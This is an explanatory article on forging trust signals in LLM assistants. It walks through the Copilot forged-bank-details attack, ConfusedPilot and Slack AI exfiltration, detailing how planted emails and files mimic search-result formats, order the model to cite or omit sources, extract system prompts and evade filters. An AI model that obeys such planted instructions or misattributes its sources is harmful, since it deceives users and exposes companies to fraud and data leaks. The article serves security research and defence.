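# How source lists, badges and verification labels in LLM applications can be forged

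## What an LLM application shows its user, and which parts the model writes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot surround a model with ordinary software, the host application, which retrieves documents, calls the model and draws the screen. Most of these products also display trust signals, which are elements on the screen that mark an answer as sourced, checked or official. Examples include numbered citations, source lists, sensitivity labels on company files, security notices and "verified" badges. Some trust signals, such as source lists, are provenance displays, meaning that they show where content came from. An origin label is a provenance display that the host application draws to name the outside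 source of a piece of content.

An attacker can usually forge a source list, badge or verification label without breaking into the application, because the model writes much of the text on the screen in response to text that strangers can supply. How far a user can trust one of these signs therefore depends on who or what produced it, and from what material.

### From question to screen

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how much notice the firm must give to end its warehouse lease. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means the host application searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model answers from them.

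The application first searches for sources. Amazon Web Services describes a web search tool in which the model issues the queries, receives a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and can reword the query and try again. Search over stored files is often simpler. For instance, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, split their documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens, ranked them with a word-matching score and kept the top five. For the lease question, the five might be two clauses of the lease, a colleague's memo, a page from a law firm's website and an email received last week from outside the company. Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or edit a shared file can supply text at this stage, and usually supplies the title and author's name too.

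The host application then builds the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Zenity Labs, a security research group, reports that Copilot combines the user's question, the fetched material and the system's instructions into one prompt. That prompt therefore contains text from the user, outsiders and the developer.

The model writes its answer from that page and sometimes inserts a citation marker, a short code such as a bracketed number that the host application turns into a visible reference. The model generates the marker the same way it generates every other token, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the passage that shaped the sentence.

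The software between the model and the screen processes the response last. In Copilot, according to Microsoft, this software looks up more company data and runs security, compliance and privacy checks before returning the response to the app. A renderer then converts the text into formatted paragraphs, links, images and buttons. Most chat renderers accept Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, so a link the model writes becomes clickable wherever the address came from, unless the developer has added a check.

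| Stage | What it holds | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's words | The user, and an outsider whose text the user pastes in |
| Search results | Passages, titles, addresses, dates | Colleagues and outsiders |
| Context | Instructions, question, passages | Developer, user and outsiders together |
| Model output | Answer, citation markers, Markdown links | The model, under the influence of the whole context |
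| Screen | Formatted text, links, source list | The developer's code, which takes much of its content from the stages above |

Providers divide the last two rows differently. In xAI's developer interface, inline citations are Markdown links inside the response text, and a separate field lists the sources that came up during search. OpenAI supplies inline citations with structured notes on each one (address, title, position in the answer) and, on request, a list of every address consulted, including many that are never cited. A single reference on the screen can thus combine a position chosen by the model, a link drawn by the host application, and a title written by the page's owner, all in the same typeface.

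### Planted instructions

The email about the lease can also contain instructions for the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone plants instructions in a document, email or web page, and a model later reads and follows them. The attacker needs no access to the application and can wait for a search to fetch the page, or send a message to a mailbox that an assistant reads. In tests on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, they put instructions in the hidden comments of a web page that the user had open. The assistant misreported search results, showed sources selectively, and sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the planted claim. These further searches matter most for source lists because they can add real references to a false statement.

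An older, related problem is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program passes them on as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the input. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs may never get an equivalent fix. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence asking for approval. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens, and all it does with that sequence is predict the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using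 its privileges for the outsider's benefit, and advises developers to limit the damage instead of counting on prevention.

Developers wrap each part of the context in a tag for its role, such as user message or tool output, and train models to treat tool output as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly these tags affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. The messages still sounded like a user, and the classifier gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and the tool role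 never more than 20%.

The four models in that test have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Leading models also resist many familiar injections, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training on known attack patterns. That training does not cover new phrasings. A cautious developer has to assume that some planted text will work, and that an attacker can sometimes make the model output anything it is able to write, including citation markers.

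### The ATLAS entry

A public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), has covered forged trust signals since March 2025. (MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government.) Technique AML.T0067, "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", describes prompts that alter parts of a response so that it looks trustworthy to the user. Besides the tone of the language, the entry names links, recommended follow-up actions, the metadata of retrieved documents, and citations. Citations have their own sub-technique, AML.T0067.000, with three variants, which the lease question can illustrate:

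- **A wrong citation.** The assistant takes "thirty days" from the planted email and puts the number of the real lease beside it.
- **An invented citation.** The assistant cites a fourth amendment to the lease, which nobody ever drew up.
- **A correct citation to attacker-supplied data.** The assistant takes "thirty days" from the email and cites the email. The reference is accurate and the email is the fraud.

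MITRE rates the technique and its sub-technique "Demonstrated", one grade below "Realized". One example is a 2024 demonstration in which researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot display forged bank details. The three variants do not include leaving out a citation, although Greshake and colleagues had described hiding sources two years before the entry appeared.

### Five assertions in a source list

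Each variant damages something different, because a reader can take a source list to assert five separate things.

| Assertion | What the reader takes it to mean | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source exists | Anyone who opens the link |
| Retrieval | The application fetched it for this question | The host application, from its own log |
| Derivation | The answer came from it | Nobody, from the text alone |
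| Support | It backs the sentence beside it | A reader who compares the two |
| Authority | Its author deserves trust | A reader who knows the field |

**Existence** is the easiest property of a cited source to test, and citations still fail the test fairly often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems of the 2024–2025 generation. Depending on the system, 5–18% did not open. For 3–13%, the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy from any date. Those pages probably never existed, although the archive has gaps and will have missed some real ones. Dead links are easy to reduce. When three models could call a link checker while answering, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each of them, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, a working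 link is weak protection against an attacker. ATLAS also lists a technique in which the attacker finds out which addresses models tend to invent, registers one and puts a page there.

A model can cite a real page that it never retrieved, because it can reproduce a well-known address from its training. The host application can detect this by comparing the cited addresses with its search log. It is harder for the application to tell where one document ends and another begins. In the attack that MITRE calls "False RAG Entry Injection", a single stored file contains text laid out like a separate search result, with a title, author and date chosen by the attacker. The application will log the file that was retrieved, but the model may cite the fake document inside it.

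**Derivation**, meaning whether the answer came from the cited source, is harder to see from outside. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Given one document that states this and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, it may still answer from training and then cite either document. If it cites the first, the citation is correct even though the answer did not come from that document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

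Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a stricter control. In one case, a model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set drawn from the web. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

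It is unclear how common the habit is in current products. Khan and Bhuyan criticize the 2024 experiment for reporting raw rates without a control run. Such rates can mislead, as in one variant of their own test, where a raw rate of 79–90% merely reflected how they had selected the passages. But they also used a far smaller model, with 7 billion parameters against 104 billion, so the gap between 57% and one in seven has more than one possible cause. They also did not stage an attack. To do so, an outsider would have to guess the answer's wording in advance, which is not very hard for a short factual question.

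Experiments on the internals of one small model also suggest that an answer and its citation are partly separate products. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document. They swapped internal activations between the two runs to see which ones made the model more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, instead of a full stop. Whether a name in the question also occurred in the document had a large effect. The model's internal state at the answer word, where one would expect a faithful citation to originate, was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying selected components 1.2 times restored more than 90% of missing citations, with negligible effect on the answers. The experiments used only this model and one-sentence documents.

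**Support** and **authority** have been measured on the most data. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages and scored 761,495 pairs of sentence and source. In 30.6% of pairs, the sentence misrepresented the page, usually by stating something the page did not contain. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A language model did the scoring and agreed well with human annotators on samples, but it judged the downloaded page, which may differ from the snippet the answering model read. Publication type is also only a rough indicator of whether an author deserves trust.

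Whether one of a citation's assertions holds reveals little about whether another does, and this is more useful to know than either total. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku did roughly the reverse, with 30.1% unsuitable and 12.3% misrepresented. Seo and colleagues also scored whether a page's purpose fitted the question. They found that 0.42% of citations failed on purpose, support and source type at once, exactly the share expected if the failures were independent. A reader who confirms that a link opens, or even that the page contains the sentence, learns almost nothing about whether to believe the page.

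### What a signal is worth

A badge helps only to the extent that forged answers carry it less often than honest ones. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 answers, 1,000 are forged, and 95% of the honest ones carry a badge. The 1% forgery rate was chosen for the arithmetic and isn't an estimate of the real rate.

| Forgeries with the badge | Forged, badge shown | Honest, badge shown | Risk with the badge | Risk without it |
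|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 94,050 | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 50 | 94,050 | about 0.05% | about 16% |

If forgeries carry the badge as often as honest answers do, a user who sees it faces the same 1% risk as before looking. If only 5% of forgeries can carry it, 50 of the 94,100 answers with a badge are false, or about 0.05%. Without the badge there remain 950 forgeries and 4,950 honest answers, and the risk is about 16%. In general, with *r* for the share of answers that are forgeries, *f* for the share of forgeries with the badge and *h* for the share of honest answers with it, the risk on seeing the badge is

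*rf* / (*rf* + (1 − *r*)*h*).

When *f* equals *h*, the two cancel and the badge doesn't help users judge the risk, however often it appears. An attacker who can add the badge at will has every reason to add it each time. Then *f* is 100%, the risk with the badge rises to 1.05%, and a missing badge becomes the reassuring sign. A missing badge is also a useful warning only if honest answers nearly always have one. If only half of them do, the risk without the badge drops from 16% to about 1.9%, and users will learn to ignore its absence.

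Lowering *f* means having the host application, rather than the model, produce the signal. With a pointer citation, for example, the model supplies only a position in a stored document, and the application checks the position and quotes the passage. This makes it hard to display an invented source, but it doesn't lower *f* for an attacker who wrote the document, because the quoted passage really is in it.

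## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the forged bank details

On August 8, 2024, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, two researchers from the security company Zenity showed how an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false payment details. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for its office software, and it answers from a company's emails, files and chats. The attacker had no user account at the company and sent a single email. When a user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account number and cited one of the user's own files.

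The speakers were Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a software engineer there. MITRE later added their demonstration to ATLAS as case AML.CS0026 and classed it as an exercise, because they carried out the attack without any real payment being made.

### An earlier version that exposed the attacker

Five days before the talk, Sharbat published a simpler attack in Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*. An employee called Jane Smith wants her colleague Kris to believe that Sharbat will be the next chief executive of Microsoft. She creates a Word file named "Microsoft Update" that opens with the question she expects Kris to ask. Copilot searches by similarity of meaning, so repeating the question makes the file a close match. To produce the rest of the file, she gives a chatbot the question and the answer she wants, and has it write a passage that would lead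 another model to that answer. Once she shares the file with Kris, it is among the documents that Copilot searches for him, even if he never accepts or opens it.

When Kris asked his question, Copilot named Sharbat, but it also showed the source file, with Jane listed as its author. Zenity Labs considered this a weakness of the attack because Kris might wonder why Jane was announcing Microsoft's appointments.

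An outsider has a harder task, because a reference to a stranger's email looks odd beneath a supplier's bank details. The slides for the August Black Hat talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot* show malicious emails next to genuine search results and note that references make detection possible. To steal a payment, the attacker therefore had to change the answer and keep the email out of the reference.

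### How the email reached the model

Copilot searches the user's mailbox by default, so an email becomes available to it on arrival. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), the recipient doesn't have to open the email, and a calendar invitation or a Teams chat message also works, even one sent on Teams by a stranger whom the user has not accepted. The bank-details attack doesn't start from an email account that the attacker already controls, although several of Bargury's other attacks do, as Fortune (2024) pointed out.

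Opening the email would not have helped the recipient much. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes an email Bargury showed a reporter, which looked harmless but held its instructions in the underlying code. Mail programs use that code for formatting and don't display it, but Copilot read it. According to the Black Hat slides, Copilot also did not distinguish external senders from internal ones, so a message from a stranger using Kris Smith's name could enter the context just as one from the real Kris could.

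The attacker also has to anticipate roughly what the user will ask. Zenity Labs considers this very easy, because Microsoft offers users ready-made prompts, such as a request to summarize their email. A question about one supplier's bank details is harder to predict. The attacker has to know that the company pays this supplier, then wait until somebody asks Copilot for the details instead of opening the last invoice.

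### What each part of the email did

Zenity first needed to know how search results are formatted for the model, which Microsoft had not published. Sharbat asked Copilot to summarize a file and then, as a supposed word game, to print its prompt in reverse. Most replies were nonsense, but after dozens of attempts, one contained a title, a file type and a modification time that matched the real file. Sharbat suspected the model had made up the rest, so he wrote a second prompt around one of the fragments, and Copilot printed the layout again. Zenity thus reconstructed the published format from the model's output, as Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* recounts, but the attack built on it worked. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reports that emails follow a similar layout, with the sender's name, address and time of receipt.

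The researchers also obtained Copilot's system prompt, which includes the name of its search function. Copilot was instructed not to discuss the prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that it output the text when asked to write it in a simple letter-shifting cipher.

Zenity used this knowledge to write an email in which each part served a different purpose. PromptRiskDB's *Citations*, a copy of the MITRE record, contains the email's text.

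| Part of the email | What it did | What the attacker had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The expected question and a finished answer | Made the search find the email, and supplied the false account number | Which supplier the company pays |
| Field names and an end mark in Copilot's own format | Made the passage look like a separate search result | The layout of search results |
| A passage posing as a correction from the user | Led the model to treat the next lines as instructions | A wording that Microsoft's filters let through |
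| An order to use only this source | Kept other documents out of the answer | Copilot's internal names for its search function and for emails |
| An order to cite in a prescribed form | Put a reference beside the answer | The notation of the citation marker |

A question about a real supplier will probably also retrieve the company's genuine records, a difficulty that Jane didn't face. The model may then receive two account numbers, and it might choose the genuine one or mention the conflict. To prevent this, the email orders the model to use only this source, repeats the order in several forms, and adds reasons why other sources would be unwelcome.

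The demonstration shows that this combination worked on Copilot in the summer of 2024. It does not give a success rate, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, as Sharbat's dozens of attempts show. The version on the slides includes an instruction about the fictional employee Kris, which suggests that the researchers had adjusted the text to their test mailbox. A real attacker couldn't see the victim's mailbox to make such adjustments, but could send many emails to many companies.

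### Which document the reference named

Read literally, the email tells Copilot to use only the email as a source and to cite it as item one, but the reference on the screen led to a genuine file. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury's list of the recordings, describes the attack as "keeping original file references for trustworthiness". Zenity Labs' later *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes Copilot giving the wrong bank information while citing "a reputable file". On the day of the talk, Schwartz's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (2024) quoted Bargury as saying the answer was "still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created". Willison, who has no connection with Zenity, linked to the video and described an incorrect reference to a source document.

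The slides suggest how an instruction to cite the email could produce a reference to something else. Copilot's server sends the details of each reference to the client, the program that displays the chat on the user's device. The model doesn't receive these details and writes only a number. If it treats the planted passage as document one, while the application's own list has the victim's file first, the model writes "one" to cite the email and the application displays the file. This is an inference from the design, but it reconciles the wording of the email with what appeared on the screen.

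If this explanation is right, the attack depended on luck or preparation, because the question had to retrieve a respectable file and that file had to appear in the source list under the number the attacker chose. In a mailbox with no documents about the supplier, item one might have been the attacker's email, and the user would have seen the same kind of clue that gave Jane away.

### Phantom references

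Three days after the talk, Sharbat and his colleague Gal Malka described the citation mechanism in Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot*. They inspected the traffic between Copilot's server and the client. Each message contained the answer twice. One field held the text for display, with the reference written in Markdown for the client to render. A hidden field held the model's original citation marker, a number in special brackets. The number gave the source's position in the list that Copilot had processed for that question.

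The software converts the marker whether the model used the item or merely followed an order to cite it. Sharbat and Malka showed this with an answer for which Copilot had searched the web, placed several pages in its context and cited one of them. When they asked it to cite the others too, it printed references to them. They could also control where in the answer a reference appeared.

In these tests the user gave the order, so he would have deceived only himself. The email to the finance department let an outsider give the same order without the user's knowledge.

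Microsoft could not have solved this by keeping the notation secret, because any customer can read it in the traffic of their own session, as the researchers did. Even an attacker who doesn't know the notation could probably tell the model in plain words to cite the first document, since the model can already write citations.

Zenity Labs found that the trick worked for files, emails and websites, but only those that Copilot had already included in the context. An attacker could not get a reference to a contract that didn't exist, or to a real one that the search had not returned.

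Planted instructions can weaken that limit by adding to the context. In a second attack shown in the Black Hat slides, the attacker expected the user to ask how to reach one of Microsoft's administration pages. The planted text made Copilot search the web for the attacker's site, hide the results, and print a short invitation followed by a citation marker. The user saw what looked like a sourced link to Microsoft's page, but it led to a fake login page that, as TechTarget explains, would collect the user's password. The cited site existed, and Copilot had retrieved it moments earlier on the attacker's instructions.

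A third attack leaked information through the choice of source. As Willison describes, hidden text made Copilot check whether Microsoft's quarterly earnings had exceeded $53 billion, then search for one of two web pages depending on the answer. Copilot displayed the result as a link to the user's email summary. If the user clicked it, the owner of the pages could tell from the visit whether the answer was yes or no. That single answer could be enough to decide whether to buy a company's shares before it reports its earnings.

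### Labels that come with the reference

A reference in Copilot could carry a second trust signal, a sensitivity label. Companies attach labels such as "Confidential" to their files, and their software uses the labels to control who may open or send the files. Zenity Labs explains that a reference to a Microsoft document inherits that document's label. The label appears in the chat and in the audit log, and it can trigger data loss prevention tools, which block or report the movement of sensitive material.

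The company chooses the label and the host application copies it from the file, so it is much harder to forge than a word the model types. But the model's marker determines which file the label comes from. If the victim's file in the bank-details attack had been marked "Confidential", Copilot would have displayed a genuine label next to a false account number. The label describes the file correctly, but a hurried user will easily think it describes the answer, and an answer that seems to come from a restricted internal record looks safer than one from an ordinary email.

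The opposite error is worse for the company's security staff. If an answer draws on a confidential file but cites only an unlabelled one, or cites nothing, the user sees no warning and the data loss prevention tool may have nothing to act on. This is why Bargury, in Zenity Labs' account of the attack, calls references the basis of Copilot's key security mechanism. The slides list label inheritance among Copilot's protections, but point out that it has gaps even without forgery, because companies don't label everything and Teams messages never have labels. In another of the recorded attacks, which starts from a compromised account, Copilot reveals sensitive content despite these controls.

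An application can avoid this dependence on the marker by taking labels from the search results. Microsoft's Retrieval API lets developers' own assistants search the index behind Copilot, and its results include sensitivity labels. A developer could give each answer the strictest label among all the documents retrieved for it, whether or not the model cites them. Some harmless answers would then look more sensitive than they are, but planted text could no longer lower a label by changing a citation.

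### What the numbered list protected

Jane's file and the forged bank details both produced a false answer with a working reference. They fail on different assertions.

| Assertion | Jane's shared file | The forged bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | True | True |
| Retrieval | True | True |
| Derivation | True | False, since the number came from the email |
| Support | True, the file contains the claim | False, the file does not contain the attacker's number |
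| Authority | False, and the author's name is visible | The file may deserve trust, but its author never wrote this number |

A Copilot citation marker could only point to an item in the list of retrieved items, so anything cited with a marker existed and had been retrieved. A model can still type the name of an imaginary file as ordinary text. The design did not ensure that the answer came from the cited item, that the item supported the answer, or that the item was authoritative. In MITRE's terms, the bank-details attack is a wrong citation, and Jane's is a correct citation to attacker-supplied data.

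The list did limit the attacker. A reference to a planted document survives checking but reveals where the claim came from. Citing the victim's own file instead hides the origin, but the reference fails as soon as anybody opens it. In the attack as Schwartz reports it, the attacker's account number replaced a correct one, so the victim's file may well have contained the right number, in which case one click could have been enough to stop the payment.

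Copilot left that click to the user. The Black Hat slides sarcastically imply that not everyone checks references every time. For exact details such as account numbers, the host application could do part of the checking by searching the cited file for the same digits and warning the user if they are missing. This would have caught the forged bank details, but it would have passed Jane's file because that file contains exactly what Copilot said it did.

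### Microsoft's response and the position since

Zenity had reported its findings to Microsoft and was still working with the company on fixes after the talk. Microsoft said in a public statement that it was investigating the reports and "continuously improving our systems" to identify and reduce such threats. Microsoft did not discuss references in the statement, which PromptRiskDB reproduces.

On August 11, 2024, none of Microsoft's controls detected or blocked the attack, according to Zenity Labs. These included Prompt Shields, a filter for finding instructions hidden in retrieved text. The researchers had counted ten protections in Copilot, and Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's staff were "working really hard". But he expected little from blocking particular phrasings, estimating that an attacker would need a few minutes on average, and a few hours at most, to replace a blocked one.

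Zenity sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in that estimate. But Microsoft's filters did fail again. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw that let a single email evade a Microsoft prompt-injection classifier and extract data from Copilot without the user clicking anything.

People have proposed fewer defences for the citation step than for the injection. Torkura (2025), in *AI Red Teaming Case Study*, lists the fourteen techniques in the ATLAS case and gives countermeasures, usually filters or logging, for all but the last two, which are the citations and the financial loss. A company that followed the list would try to keep planted instructions out, but would have no separate protection for the citations if some got in.

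Researchers have kept finding flaws in Copilot, and Microsoft has kept patching them. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several that its author reported in 2025, including one that let attackers plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, and says they are now fixed. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. This chain of bugs could have exposed a user's emails and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft has also observed numerous real-world attempts to influence assistants' answers by planting product recommendations in their memory through web buttons that offer an AI summary.

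These cases concern stolen data and altered memories, so they don't show whether an outsider's email can still dictate a reference in Copilot. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Hacking Your Enterprise Copilot* (2025) lists the bank-details recording among its talk materials, but the recording is not a new test. Microsoft may have blocked the original wording, changed the way markers become references, or done both. Blocking the wording would stop only the original email, while changing the references could protect users even when the injection succeeds.

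A company can test its own installation with two documents that disagree. It would store an internal file with one invented account number and send an email from an outside address with another number and instructions for Copilot. Testers would then ask Copilot for the number many times, varying the wording of the instructions in the email, and record the number and the reference separately for each answer. If Copilot gives the number from the email, the injection worked, and the reference shows whether a reader could tell: a reference to the email reveals the number's source, while a reference to the internal file means that the 2024 attack still works.

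## Answers that leave out their source

The attacker in the bank-details demonstration needed a respectable file for Copilot to cite. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that getting Copilot to cite nothing takes less preparation. The researchers, from the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems, studied an attack by an employee of the victim's company. The employee can save and share files as usual, but has no access to the victim's other documents and never touches the victim's chat.

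### Two sales reports

The example is a fictional company that sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, reports that fourth-quarter revenue rose in all three districts, reaching $25.3 million in the largest, and that the company will expand into a fourth. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a report with a similar title and the same layout. Her version says that revenue fell in all three districts, to $5.3 million in the largest, and that the company is closing its Whoville operations. She shares the file with Alice and with Bob, the executive who makes the decision.

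False figures alone were not enough to mislead Bob. When he asked about jacket sales, Copilot described both reports, named both authors and linked to both files, so he could see that one report had to be wrong, and Eve would have had to explain herself.

Eve then added a sentence saying that her report took precedence over all others and that Copilot should cite nothing else. Copilot now mentioned only the fall in sales. The added sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues believe that the search still fetched Alice's report but the model left it out because of that sentence. The answer still named Eve and linked to her report, which could have given her away as Jane Smith's file did.

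Another added instruction told Copilot not to cite the file, giving privacy as the reason. Copilot then repeated the false account without an author, a title or a link. Bob no longer saw that the reports conflicted, nor did he see the name that might have made him suspicious.

Such additions will be hard to filter out because legitimate office documents contain similar sentences. A new price list often includes a note that it replaces earlier ones, and a complaint to the personnel department may include a request not to name its author. Ignoring every instruction in a retrieved document isn't a good solution either. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a sales summary that follows a tutorial, which the model can't produce without following the tutorial's instructions.

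The answers printed in the paper are probably illustrations rather than exact transcripts. They combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentages, so the largest district has $25.3 million in sales and a 35% fall, a combination that appears in neither report. In the failed attack, the two links are also in the wrong order. Copilot may have made these mistakes, or the researchers may have made them when copying the text.

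### Delays, not success rates

For the measurements, the team stored documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. They generated the documents from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, using a script that could fill 500 folders with 1,000 files each. They then added 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic under attack, plus false ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. They asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and noted when the answer changed.

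With 100 genuine documents and one false one, Copilot switched to the false account after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 false ones, it took 406 seconds. Removing the citation took 213 to 687 seconds as a first step, but 38 to 107 seconds once the attacker had made Copilot rely on the false report. The attack took longer but still worked when the attacker could open only half of the genuine documents on the topic.

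These figures measure how long the answer took to change, not how often the attack works. An instruction that works once in ten tries will also change the answer eventually, and this method would record it as a slow success. The paper attributes the delays to indexing, the process by which Copilot periodically updates a searchable copy of the company's files. This is plausible, because adding more false documents lengthened the delay, even though it should have made a false one easier to find. But the tables don't show how often Bob would get the uncited answer on an ordinary day. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does report success rates for a related task. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts made an AI agent take a harmful action, generally without revealing it in the final answer.

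### A link to a deleted report

The searchable copy also let Eve hide what she had done. After she deleted her report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and displayed a link that led to a "not found" page. When she kept the file but erased the false text, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds. Copilot's compliance check, which runs before the answer appears, did not test whether the source still existed.

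Copilot had retrieved a real source here, but Bob could no longer read it. Readers who find a dead link like this may assume that the model invented the address. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that Bob couldn't identify the attacker, although Eve is still named as the file's author in the link in their printed example.

Forty-two seconds is a short time, and Eve would have to know when Bob would ask. But the false figures can last much longer if Bob copies them into a memo. Copilot may later retrieve the memo for somebody else and cite Bob, a senior colleague who believed what he wrote. That citation would open and support the answer, even though Eve's original might be long gone. The researchers describe this spread as a scenario, but they did test one combination of attacks, in which Eve first made Copilot rely on her report and then deleted it.

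An application could keep a copy of each passage it uses so that readers can still inspect a deleted source, but companies delete some files so that nobody can read them. In a related test, Copilot kept using a confidential document for 164 seconds after it was deleted, which is itself a leak. A safer application would check that each source still exists just before showing the answer, and would warn the user or search again if one was missing.

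### The message that Slack AI did not cite

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, answers questions using a company's messages. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor described an attack on it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. The victim had stored an API key, a secret code that lets programs use a service, in a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted a single message there.

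Slack AI also searched public channels that the user had not joined, so when the victim asked for the key, it fetched both the private message and the attacker's. It followed the attacker's instructions, displaying a false error notice with a link for logging in again and putting the key in the link's address. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker.

The answer's only citation correctly identified the victim's private channel as the source of the key. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, which had supplied the error notice and the link, and that message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. Unlike Eve's report, the message did not ask the model to leave out a citation. The model may have cited only the message that held the key because the user had asked about the key.

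In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a summary of a colleague's messages. Slack AI again displayed the attacker's link, but this time it cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of companies' AI tools, calls the citation behaviour "fairly stochastic". Two examples aren't enough to tell whether the citation changed by chance or because the question was different.

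In its first response, on August 19, Slack's security team called the evidence insufficient because the reference in one of PromptArmor's videos showed that the information came from a public channel, which every member may read. The next day, PromptArmor published its findings and Slack deployed a patch. Slack (2024) said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data and described the attack as possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances". Slack did not discuss the missing citation in this statement.

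### What has changed in both products

Slack now lists several protections for its AI features, including measures against prompt injection, a filter for web addresses and checks on the format of the output. The default content filter is also meant to block prompt attacks. The address filter is relevant to the link in PromptArmor's attack, but Slack does not list any check that an answer cites every message it draws on. Slack said in an earlier help page that results "include citations to the source message", but now says that responses "may include citations". It may have changed the wording because it has added features that don't search for anything, but an uncited answer is now consistent with its documentation.

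Copilot's access records show administrators which files it has used, but they once could leave out a file if the answer didn't link to it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* confirmed in August 2025 that Microsoft had fixed this. The fix helps investigators afterwards, but Bob doesn't see these records when he reads an answer. It is unclear whether a colleague's document can still make Copilot leave a citation out of its answer.

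### Why a missing source is harder to notice

A false citation gives the reader something to check. Anyone who opened the file cited for the forged bank details could have searched it for the account number. When the citation is missing, the reader has to think of a document that isn't on the screen. Bob might look for a regional manager's quarterly report because he expects one to exist, but a new employee probably would not.

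RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that a missing source link can make a claim more credible, because users may assume the claim comes from Copilot's general knowledge. They did not test this on users. The effect seems unlikely for a private company's sales figures, which Copilot can only have found in a file, and more plausible for a question about tax law.

Users also see many uncited answers when there is no attack. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 13,929 answers that eleven search models gave to real users' questions in March and April 2025. Thirty percent contained no citation to a page in the search log. The share was 92% for Google's Gemini models, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 11% for Perplexity's Sonar models. These models are old, and the answers came through developer interfaces, so current consumer apps may cite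 more often.

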